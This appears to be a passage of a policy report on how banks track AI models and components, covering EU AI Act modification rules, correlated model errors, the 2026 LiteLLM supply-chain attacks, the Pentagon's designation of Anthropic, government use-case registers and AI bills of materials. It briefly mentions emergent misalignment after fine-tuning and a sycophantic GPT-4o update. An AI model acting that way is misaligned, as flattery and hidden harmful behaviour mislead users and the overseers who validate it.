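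The rule also depends on who makes the change. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the threshold applies only to downstream firms, while the original provider's later changes count as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer could therefore change a hosted model considerably and still be supplying the same model under the Act. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. A bank can't rely on the legal definition of a new model to tell whether its March validation still holds.

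### Is computing power the right measure?

The obvious criticism is that the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg warn against assuming that a small dataset means a small modification, citing the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning on insecure code. They add that the threshold can't capture changes to system prompts, filters or retrieved documents, which involve no training. Endal and colleagues, who advise or work for companies that have to apply the rules, also complain that downstream firms may find the amount of computing hard to measure.

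The Commission acknowledges that computing is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. It chose this measure because firms can estimate it fairly easily, and it set the threshold high so that most of them can build on existing models without taking on a model provider's duties. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which the original provider couldn't have foreseen or documented. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would have treated models of different sizes unequally. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet the threshold and described the rule as mainly meant for the future.

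Hacker and Holweg consider three tests. The first would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough testing showed that its risks hadn't materially changed. They think this fits the logic of the Act best but would be too much work for many smaller firms. The second is the Commission's approach, which they find clear but incomplete. They prefer the third, a combination they call compute and consequence scanning. A firm would become the provider if it exceeded the Commission's one-third compute threshold, or if a structured review found that its modification created major risks.

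The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech, or on data with a known bias that could affect who gets car insurance, would not. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would also pass, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might not. The paper argues that, for most retrieval systems, liability law and the rules on high-risk systems already give firms enough reason to be careful.

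This is a better test in principle, because it is based on harm. But it relies on firms to foresee the consequences of fine-tuning, which the experiments on emergent misalignment suggest they often can't. To catch unexpected effects, a firm would have to test the finished model, which is the burden Hacker and Holweg wanted to spare smaller firms. The firm would also be assessing itself, with a strong incentive to find no major risk. Hacker and Holweg themselves advise companies to arrange their role and contracts to avoid provider status where they can.

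Hacker and Holweg also disagree with practitioners about branding. They would extend the rebranding rule to general-purpose models by analogy, so that a company offering "PromptCompany-GPT" to its staff would become the model's provider, while one that chose a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" would not. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under a name of its own. The company concluded that it wasn't a model provider because it had only added prompts and retrieval. The Commission's guidelines on modification support that conclusion, since they focus on changes to the model rather than its name.

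The loan assistant's vendor is the provider of a high-risk system regardless of the threshold, so it will have to test the whole product, including any effects of its fine-tuning. The threshold's weakness matters more for products outside Annex III, such as a general chatbot or a tool that prices car insurance. A firm could make one of these much worse by fine-tuning it, and no provider would have a duty under the Act to evaluate the result.

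### What the EU database will contain

The Act also creates a public register that resembles an inventory. A provider must register itself and any system covered by Annex III in an EU database run by the Commission before putting the system on the market. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and those for policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. The entry gives the provider's name, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities that use such systems must also register their use.

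A private bank doesn't have to register as a deployer, so the loan assistant's entry would name the vendor but not the banks that use it. An applicant therefore couldn't look up which system had assessed her. If the bank became the provider, it would have to make its own entry.

The list of required information does not include the base model. Anyone searching the database for every lending product built on a particular model would find only those whose providers had mentioned the model in their descriptions. Providers must explain in their technical documentation how they used or modified models trained by others, but they keep that documentation for the authorities. Hacker and Holweg propose a separate database of general-purpose models and their modifications. It could connect products that share a base model, but only if it included small modifications, because a register limited to firms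 above the one-third threshold would contain almost none of these products.

Providers must also register systems that fall under an Annex III heading but that they consider harmless enough to be exempt. The 2026 amendments shortened these entries by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries. The provider must still write down its assessment, and the authorities can ask for it, but the public will see only which exemption the provider relied on.

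### What applies now

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the 2026 changes. These are the dates that matter most to firms that adapt or use general-purpose models:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited uses; staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, with fines; transparency rules, for example for chatbots |
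| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply with the model rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including credit assessment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The developer of the loan assistant's base model may already have to give the vendor documentation, and the Commission can fine it for not doing so. The vendor and the bank currently have few duties, mainly to help their staff understand AI. Article 25 is among the postponed provisions, so nobody can yet become the provider of a high-risk system by rebranding or repurposing one. Lawmakers said they delayed these provisions because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

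The amendments postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the article on registering systems in the database is in the fifth. Since the first section defines high-risk systems, a provider presumably has nothing to register until that section applies.

Systems already in use get more favourable treatment. If a vendor puts a type of high-risk system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Other customers can buy the same unchanged product later and benefit too. The loan assistant was in service by March 2026, so it could stay outside the rules indefinitely if nobody changed it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

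Because of the exemption, the vendor will need a record of the assistant's design as it stood in December 2027, and will have to decide whether each later change is significant. Replacing the base model probably would be, while a small edit to the system prompt probably wouldn't. To stay exempt, the vendor might also keep an old base model even when a newer one worked better. With a hosted model, the vendor couldn't do this for long, because the developer will eventually withdraw it.

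## What happened when a shared model or component failed or was withdrawn?

When a developer withdraws an old version of a base model, every product built on that version has to change at about the same time. An outage, a ban or a security breach can force the same changes without notice. An inventory is supposed to show which uses depend on the same model or component, and several incidents in 2026 tested whether firms knew this.

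### Twenty uses, one base model

Suppose a bank has 20 uses of AI, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 a year, whether or not the uses have anything in common. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 happen in the same year is

$$0.02^{20} \approx 10^{-34}$$

which is practically impossible. If all 20 uses run on one base model and a fault in that model causes every failure, the chance is 2%. Most banks would be somewhere in between. In the middle column below, each use has a 1% chance of failing because of the base model and a 1% chance of failing for reasons of its own.

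| | Independent failures | Half from a shared fault | All from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 33% | 19% | 2% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | About 10⁻³⁴ | 1% | 2% |

The bank with the shared base has fewer bad years, which makes the risk easy to miss. It would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure, and its managers might then conclude that the arrangement was safe.

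Whether the products fail independently or together matters most for the bank's fallback plans. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more in the same year is about one in 26,000, so a small reserve of trained staff could cover for whichever product broke. The same reserve would help little if the loan assistant, the complaints chatbot, the fraud-alert tool and 17 other products stopped on the same morning.

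Sharing a base model may also make each failure less likely, because a large developer can afford more testing than 20 small ones. If sharing cut the yearly chance of failure from 2% to 1%, the bank would expect half as many product failures, but would have a 1% chance each year of losing all the products at once. A bank could reasonably accept that risk, provided it knows which products are affected.

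### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Buying from several developers is an obvious precaution. To find out how much variety it brings, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, the models matched 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

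These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. People who write exam questions include tempting wrong answers, so even unrelated test-takers would often choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake.

Having the same developer raised the match rate by only 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Accuracy mattered more. The team's regression for the first collection implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of their shared errors. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is

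$$0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 \approx 0.74$$

A bank that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than it hoped. The models in the study are now old, but if more accurate models still agree on their mistakes more often, current ones do so even more.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Anyone filling in the base model column of an inventory would have treated the two as unrelated if they had listed one under Google and the other under Writer.

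The team also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Much of that gap is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But if one model scores an applicant wrongly, another is likely to do the same, and this could also happen to a borrower who applies to several banks.

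Correlated errors also mislead validators. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it scored less accurate models too high because it marked mistakes as correct when it would have made the same ones. A validator who uses a language model to grade the loan assistant's summaries should check a sample of the grades by hand, even if the grader comes from another company.

An inventory that groups uses by base model will miss some mistakes that those uses share. It is more useful for events that affect one company's products but not another's, such as an outage, a breach or a ban.

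### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, base models and the applications people use. It describes chips as the most concentrated. For models, it relies on the British regulators' survey, in which the three leading developers accounted for 44% of the times firms named a model provider in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. This share counts mentions, so it doesn't measure how much of firms' work depends on each developer. The three largest cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use.

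A bank can depend on one of these companies without buying anything from it. The Financial Stability Board uses the term "nth-party" for a supplier further up the chain, such as the cloud company that hosts the vendor's loan assistant. It counts dependencies on such suppliers among the hardest to assess. It also notes that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract, and that banks have little recourse if an open-source library has a serious bug.

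Supervisors were not well placed to fill the gap. In early 2025 the Board surveyed financial authorities and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about third-party AI, but only a few tried to assess how critical it was. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth whether banks could replace these services. Banks seemed to make limited use of generative AI in critical operations at the time, so the question was less urgent than it is now.

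Too many suppliers can make systems complex and hard to manage, so the Board doesn't conclude that banks should simply use more of them. Its suggested indicators include the time needed to switch from one AI service to another. A bank could estimate this time for each use and record it in its own inventory.

There is some evidence that a shared outage can affect markets. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, return variance and the gap between buying and selling prices. The study is about investors' use of ChatGPT, much of which wouldn't appear in any bank's records.

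### LiteLLM, March 2026

Firms had trouble finding components buried in other products long before the incidents of 2026. In December 2021, after a serious flaw was disclosed in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to keep logs, firms searched their own software and asked suppliers about theirs. A list of applications was little help because it did not show which ones contained the library.

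LiteLLM is in a similar position in AI products. It is free software that lets a program use models from many developers through one interface. Many firms run it as a central gateway that forwards requests to the models, tracks spending and stores the access key for each supplier. The loan assistant's vendor might well use it to reach the base model, and the bank would have no way to tell.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), they got in through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build process had installed. The attackers did not tamper with any model, so the attack would not have made a bank's list of models any less accurate.

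It isn't clear how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and reports more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure of 152 minutes fits the download numbers better than 40 minutes does. PyPI estimates that programmers and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. If the 119,000 downloads had happened in 40 minutes, the rate would have been nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate. Over 152 minutes, it comes to about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. The other installs were presumably set to use a particular older version, and PyPI concludes that 40–50% of all installs took the newest one.

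Any firm that had installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version needed to check its systems. So did firms that had never chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, which was the first to report the attack to PyPI, came across it. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed the package on a FutureSearch machine, and an engineer investigated after a bug in the malicious code crashed the machine. FutureSearch also used LiteLLM in its own product, so a good inventory might have listed it there, but that entry wouldn't have led anyone to the plugin.

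To help firms find out whether they had installed either of the two versions, LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search the logs of every automated build for the version numbers. A firm that had kept those logs could search them this way, but it would still have to check employees' computers.

Many firms apparently didn't find out for a long time that they had been hit. On 11 August, almost five months after the attack, the security company CloudSEK estimated that it had affected more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. As the blogger paddo (2026) argues in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, nothing would have prompted most firms to look, since the affected builds finished normally. But the build logs recorded which versions a job had installed, so paddo goes too far in arguing that none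 of these organisations had any way to work out whether they had been hit until 11 August.

A firm that isn't on CloudSEK's list can't assume it is safe either. CloudSEK worked out the names from stolen data that the attackers had left in public, so its list includes only the firms it could identify from that data. SC Media notes that CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. SecurityWeek's Arghire later added that another security company, SOCRadar, had found that most of the 2,500 were hit earlier, probably through Trivy.

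If SOCRadar is right, many firms that searched only for LiteLLM were looking for the wrong component. The most helpful inventory field would have been a list of each product's software components with exact versions. But even a complete list of LiteLLM's components might leave out Trivy, because Trivy is a scanner that only checked the software during the build. A firm would also have to record the tools on its build machines.

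### LiteLLM again, October 2026

In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the program and everything it needs, were the safest. The image specified exact versions of its components, so it did not include the bad release. A firm could have concluded that official images were safe.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. This time the official images were affected too. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that PyPI offered it from 13:39 to 15:23 German time, and that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images until 16:20.

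If a firm had recorded its gateway under one of those labels, such as "LiteLLM, main-stable", its inventory entry would have been correct on both 20 and 21 October, even though the software behind the label changed from safe to malicious between those dates. The entry would have needed the exact version number or, better, a digital fingerprint of the file. Recording that LiteLLM had signed the software wouldn't have helped, because the attacker controlled the release process that produced the signature.

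According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The company noticed at the time and removed the file, but didn't cancel the key. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the bad version. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

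Four and a half hours is very little time for a bank to email every department and wait for replies. With a searchable record of components, it could have identified within minutes which keys to replace. Without one, the cautious course was to replace every key that might have been exposed.

Some protection requires no records. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore packages published in, for example, the past three days. It would have kept out both the March and the October releases, because PyPI removed each within three hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the firm makes an exception for them.

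### Gateway faults without an attacker

A gateway can also fail without being attacked. LiteLLM (2026) reports two of its own incidents from the summer of 2026 that involved no malicious code and no fault in a model.

In early July, an update interfered with prompt caching, which lets customers pay less for text that the supplier has already processed. The fault lasted six days and affected people who used Claude Code through LiteLLM and Amazon's cloud. Customers who reported the problem saw their daily spending double or triple. The answers were still correct, so a validator who tested only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

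The September incident was an outage at a single large customer. The model supplier's service kept failing while the customer's Redis database was unreachable. A change LiteLLM made in August then caused its record of failed attempts to grow until the servers ran out of memory. Thousands of requests failed over three days. The inventory might have shown which products used the LiteLLM gateway and would therefore stop, but nobody could have predicted the fault from a list of components.

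A new version of LiteLLM stopped FutureSearch from billing its customers. FutureSearch labelled each request to the gateway so that it could bill the right customer, but the new version removed such labels unless an administrator had allowed them. The requests still worked and the model suppliers still charged FutureSearch, but its billing program found no costs and deducted nothing from customers. The release notes listed the change, but FutureSearch overlooked it. An inventory could have caught this only if it listed the gateway and its version, and named someone responsible for reading the notes.

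### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

A customer may also have to stop using a model that still works. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk.

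The Defense Department used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful and described it as retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from Defense Department work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

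Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary. The judge in California had found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand. Katsas's reasoning is relevant to other customers because a supplier can change a model after they have come to rely on it.

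Few firms would have predicted from their own risk ratings that the Defense Department would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic is an American company that had recently won a large Pentagon contract.

The restriction covers defence contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work. A contractor therefore had to know which of its products ran on Claude, including those bought from other vendors, and which of those it used for the Pentagon. Suppose the bank's three products all run on Claude and the bank also processes payments for the Defense Department. If it uses the fraud-alert tool to check those payments, it has to replace the model in that tool, but it can keep the loan assistant and the complaints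 chatbot unchanged. The bank needs inventory entries that link each product's base model to its uses, because a list of base models would flag all three products and a list of uses might flag none.

The news reports cover the lawsuits rather than the contractors, so they don't show how long the searches took. A single search wouldn't have been enough, because the legal position changed in August and again in September.

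After a bank finds the affected uses, it has to move each one to a new base model and test it again. At about two working weeks of grading per use, 20 uses would take one person 40 weeks, or five people eight weeks. A bank with 20 different base models would have the same amount of testing to do over the years, but rarely all at once. For each important use, the most useful inventory field here is a replacement model that the bank has already tested.

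A supplier that retires an old version creates the same work, though it usually announces a date. The bank benefits from that notice only if its vendor passes it on.

### Which incidents would a list of models have caught?

The model caused some incidents, the software around it caused others, and some had no technical cause. The table includes two earlier incidents for comparison.

| Incident | What went wrong | Would searching by base model have found the affected uses? |
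|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model | Yes, if the entry separated ChatGPT from dated API versions |
| Anthropic's faults, August–September 2025 | The systems running the model | Partly, because the effect also depended on the host |
| Malicious LiteLLM releases, 2026 | The gateway | No |
| Higher bills for Claude Code, July 2026 | The gateway | Partly, but most Claude users were unaffected |
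| Server outage, September 2026 | The gateway and a database | No |
| The Pentagon's ban on Claude, 2026 | Access to a working model | Yes, if the entry also recorded which uses were for the Pentagon |

A column for the base model would have helped greatly in the first and last cases but little or not at all in the LiteLLM attacks, and the reverse is true of a column for the gateway. The table can't show which kind of failure is more common, because half of its rows come from one unusually open company, LiteLLM, which has published 17 posts labelled as incident reports. A competitor that has published none may have had just as many incidents.

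The severity of these incidents is also hard to compare. The LiteLLM attacks exposed a great many credentials, but that doesn't prove anyone used them. A flawed base model could do less visible damage for longer. For example, it could leave debts out of loan summaries at several banks, and there might be no crash to alert an engineer.

### Did good records help anyone?

Incidents that good records prevented rarely become public, because a firm that finds where it is exposed within an hour and replaces its keys has nothing to announce. Collections of cases like these therefore make records look less useful than they are. Such collections also can't show how many firms with excellent inventories were harmed anyway.

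LiteLLM itself came closest to saying that knowing its components had helped. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the French AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told customers they didn't need to act, because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use its package. The company could be that definite because it knew what was in its own code. But it didn't credit an inventory, and it had a strong reason to reassure people two months after its own breach.

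The March attack gives better evidence. The official Docker image escaped because LiteLLM kept a file that listed the exact version of each component. The installation software follows that file, so anyone who wants a different version has to change the file first. This makes the file much more likely to keep matching the product than an inventory entry, which only describes the product and can stay the same when the product changes.

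Such a file protects a firm only if the versions it lists are safe, and it doesn't control a hosted base model. The bank also can't keep one for the loan assistant, because the vendor installs the software.

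## Can records of uses and components do what a list of models cannot?

The vendor knows which components it built into the loan assistant, and the bank knows what it uses the assistant for. An ordinary inventory entry includes little of either. Governments have promoted two other kinds of record. Use-case registers list the purposes an organisation uses AI for, and AI bills of materials list the components of an AI system. A bank could link the two so that its staff can trace a component to every use that depends on it.

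### The US register of use cases

An executive order of December 2020 required American federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The current instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, under its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list each scenario in which they use AI for their work, whether they built or bought the AI, and even if it is embedded in other software. An agency that is unsure whether to list something should usually list it. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research are exempt. The Federal Reserve's board left generative AI out of its guidance for banks, but the same memorandum requires the board to list its own uses, which it does in the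 Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*.

Banks could copy two of the agencies' rules. An agency can report 20 everyday kinds of AI, such as tools that summarise long reports or draft documents, once for the whole organisation. This saves a lot of form-filling, but readers can't tell which office relies on a tool. An agency must also keep a discontinued use in the following year's inventory and never reuse its identifier, whereas the 2026 guidance for American banks no longer mentions retired models.

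The form is much less useful for finding shared dependencies, because it has a field for the vendor's name but none for the base model or its version. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude through a contract with the software company Palantir. A civilian agency with the same arrangement could fill in every field correctly and name only Palantir.

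The register has grown quickly, but it is hard to say by how much. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024. Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which by Brookings' figures is more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use hadn't changed much and that it was now including research projects.

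Agencies must answer extra questions about "high-impact" uses, including whether they tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal its results. There were 445 such uses in 2025, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information. An agency can also avoid the questions by deciding that the AI isn't the "principal basis" for a decision. According to FedScoop, agencies presumed 110 uses were high-impact and then ruled that they weren't. A bank could use the same argument about the loan assistant, because a loan officer makes the final decision.

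Some agencies left out the identifiers needed to follow a use from one year to the next. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, but could match only a little over 1,000. Of these, 32 had lost their high-risk label since 2024.

### What auditors found behind the entries

There is outside evidence on the accuracy of the inventory kept by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, but none for banks' inventories. GAO audited the IRS's internal inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The auditors checked the entries against one another, read other documents and interviewed officials about uses that seemed to be missing.

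They found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. Some entries were also very late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify employees who might be security threats, but the tool didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025.

The omissions are more relevant to banks. The inventory left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me used AI. It also left out purchased tools that help build criminal cases. The agency hadn't searched its existing contracts for AI, and procurement officials warned that keyword searches could miss some AI tools because a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology. Swiss banks also had difficulty identifying AI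 in the software they bought.

The IRS and its auditor, GAO, also disagreed about what counts as one use case. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to find taxpayers who might be breaking the rules. The inventory listed all three uses as one entry. IRS officials said this was right because the uses had a similar goal, while GAO wanted separate entries because the risks could differ. An organisation that counts uses must therefore still decide where one ends and the next begins, as banks must with models, but it can examine the uses for itself.

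The IRS had a process for checking entries but suspended it in early 2025 after staff cuts. It then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. That was probably right as an emergency measure, but it shows how quickly a register can decline when nobody has time to maintain it.

Other agencies have had similar problems. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 add missing information to their inventories and align the data with the guidance. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, and its officials told GAO they couldn't determine why there had been no earlier ones. In September the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*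 (2026).

### Britain's register of tools

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, organises its records by tool. The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines a tool as a product, application or device that uses complex algorithms to help with a specific problem. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each record has two tiers, a plain summary for the public and technical detail for experts.

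The standard became mandatory for central government in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 published records by spring 2026. It also says departments met a commitment to publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025, though a department that overlooked a tool would still have met it. The British total isn't comparable with the American one, since one tool can serve several uses.

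### What goes into an AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, including components inside other components. Security teams use it to find which products contain a faulty library. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and a program can search thousands of these bills at once.

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Version 3.0 of SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets, with fields for the type of model, its training, known limitations, safety risks and degree of autonomy. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a name, a version, a supplier and a licence, and attaches a model card with details such as datasets and limitations. Both formats can record which component depends on which. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026), who built a tool that produces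 SPDX bills automatically, report in *AIGen* that such tools were still scarce in July 2026.

Governments have begun to say what a bill should contain. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries outlined the idea in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), then published a list of about 50 elements in May 2026. In that list, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) covers several things that are missing from the bank's row:

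- the name, version and producer of each model, where the producers can include the firm that fine-tuned it
- the model's lineage, including the model it descends from
- a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model file
- outside services that the system calls
- which components include or derive from which others, so that a program can draw the connections.

Whoever writes the bill should enter "unknown" for any version or file they can't see. System prompts aren't among the elements, so the bank's own instructions would need a separate record. The group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide by itself, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

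The list is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that elements described as "not mandatory" can't serve as a minimum. They also object that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for firms to fill in consistently. They want a smaller set that vendors could supply now, plus a full software bill of materials for the ordinary software around the model. The LiteLLM attacks, which left the models untouched, support the case for including that software. Governments updated their advice on software bills of materials in July 2026, in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

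### How complete are the bills?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) report the largest test so far in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They used an OWASP tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models, each downloaded more than 100 times. The tool scored each bill out of 100. The average was 54, and none scored above 69.

| Field | Share of bills that contain it |
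|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Even 54 is a flattering score. The tool awards up to 20 points for the required structure, 20 for metadata, 20 for basic facts about the model, 30 for the model card and 10 for links. With the average result in each category, the total before penalties is

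$$20(1.00) + 20(0.40) + 20(0.82) + 30(0.20) + 10(0.68) \approx 57$$

About 44 of these points come from the first three terms, which mostly cover details like the file format, name and supplier. The model card, where a validator would look first, contributes only about six.

The zero for intended use is probably due as much to the tool as to the people who uploaded the models. Many developers describe intended uses, so it is unlikely that none of the nearly 98,000 models had such a description. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's rules may affect which fields it fills. None of the fields they counted names the base model, which is a bigger gap for a bank because a bill could score well without helping anyone trace a shared dependency.

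These bills describe public models and come from public pages. A vendor that generates a bill from its own build system would have much better information, and a bank can ask for such a bill in a contract. But a bill of materials can't show which of the bank's departments uses the product, or who in the bank is accountable for it.

### The loan assistant as linked records

The bank can connect parts with uses by giving each part and each use its own record and noting there what it depends on. Mathematicians call this structure a graph. The loan assistant's graph might look like this, with invented versions and an added calculator that checks whether a borrower can afford the repayments.

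| Record | Version | Who controls it | Owner at the bank | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use: recommending personal loans | Approved March 2026 | The bank | Head of personal lending | Loan assistant |
| Loan assistant | 4.2 | Vendor | Head of personal lending | All the parts below except the base model |
| Bank's instructions | 7 | Lending team | Head of personal lending | – |
| Lending policy (document store) | February 2026 | Credit policy team | Head of credit policy | – |
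| Affordability calculator (tool) | 2.1 | Credit policy team | Head of credit policy | – |
| Vendor's prompt and filters | Unknown | Vendor | Vendor manager | – |
| Hosting service | Unknown | Cloud company | Vendor manager | – |
| Fine-tuned model | March 2026 | Vendor | Vendor manager | Base model |
| Base model | Version 1, per vendor's statement | Developer | Vendor manager | – |

The vendor manager can't change the base model, but her job is to find out about changes to it and enter them. The bank adds similar records for its complaints chatbot and fraud-alert tool, and both lead to the same record for version 1 of the base model. Suppose the chatbot also retrieves the lending policy.

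To find out which uses depend on the base model, a program starts at the base model's record and follows the links backwards until it reaches a use. To find out what needs retesting, it compares dates. Let *D*(*u*) be everything that use *u* depends on, directly or through other parts. If *C*(*w*) is the date of the last change to part *w*, and *T*(*u*) is the date of the last full test of the use, then the use needs a new check when

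$$\max_{w \in D(u)} C(w) > T(u)$$

The bank last tested the loan assistant in March. If the credit policy team rewrites the lending policy in May, the latest change is more recent than the test, so the assistant goes on the list.

| Question | Answer from the one-row entry | Answer from linked records |
|---|---|---|
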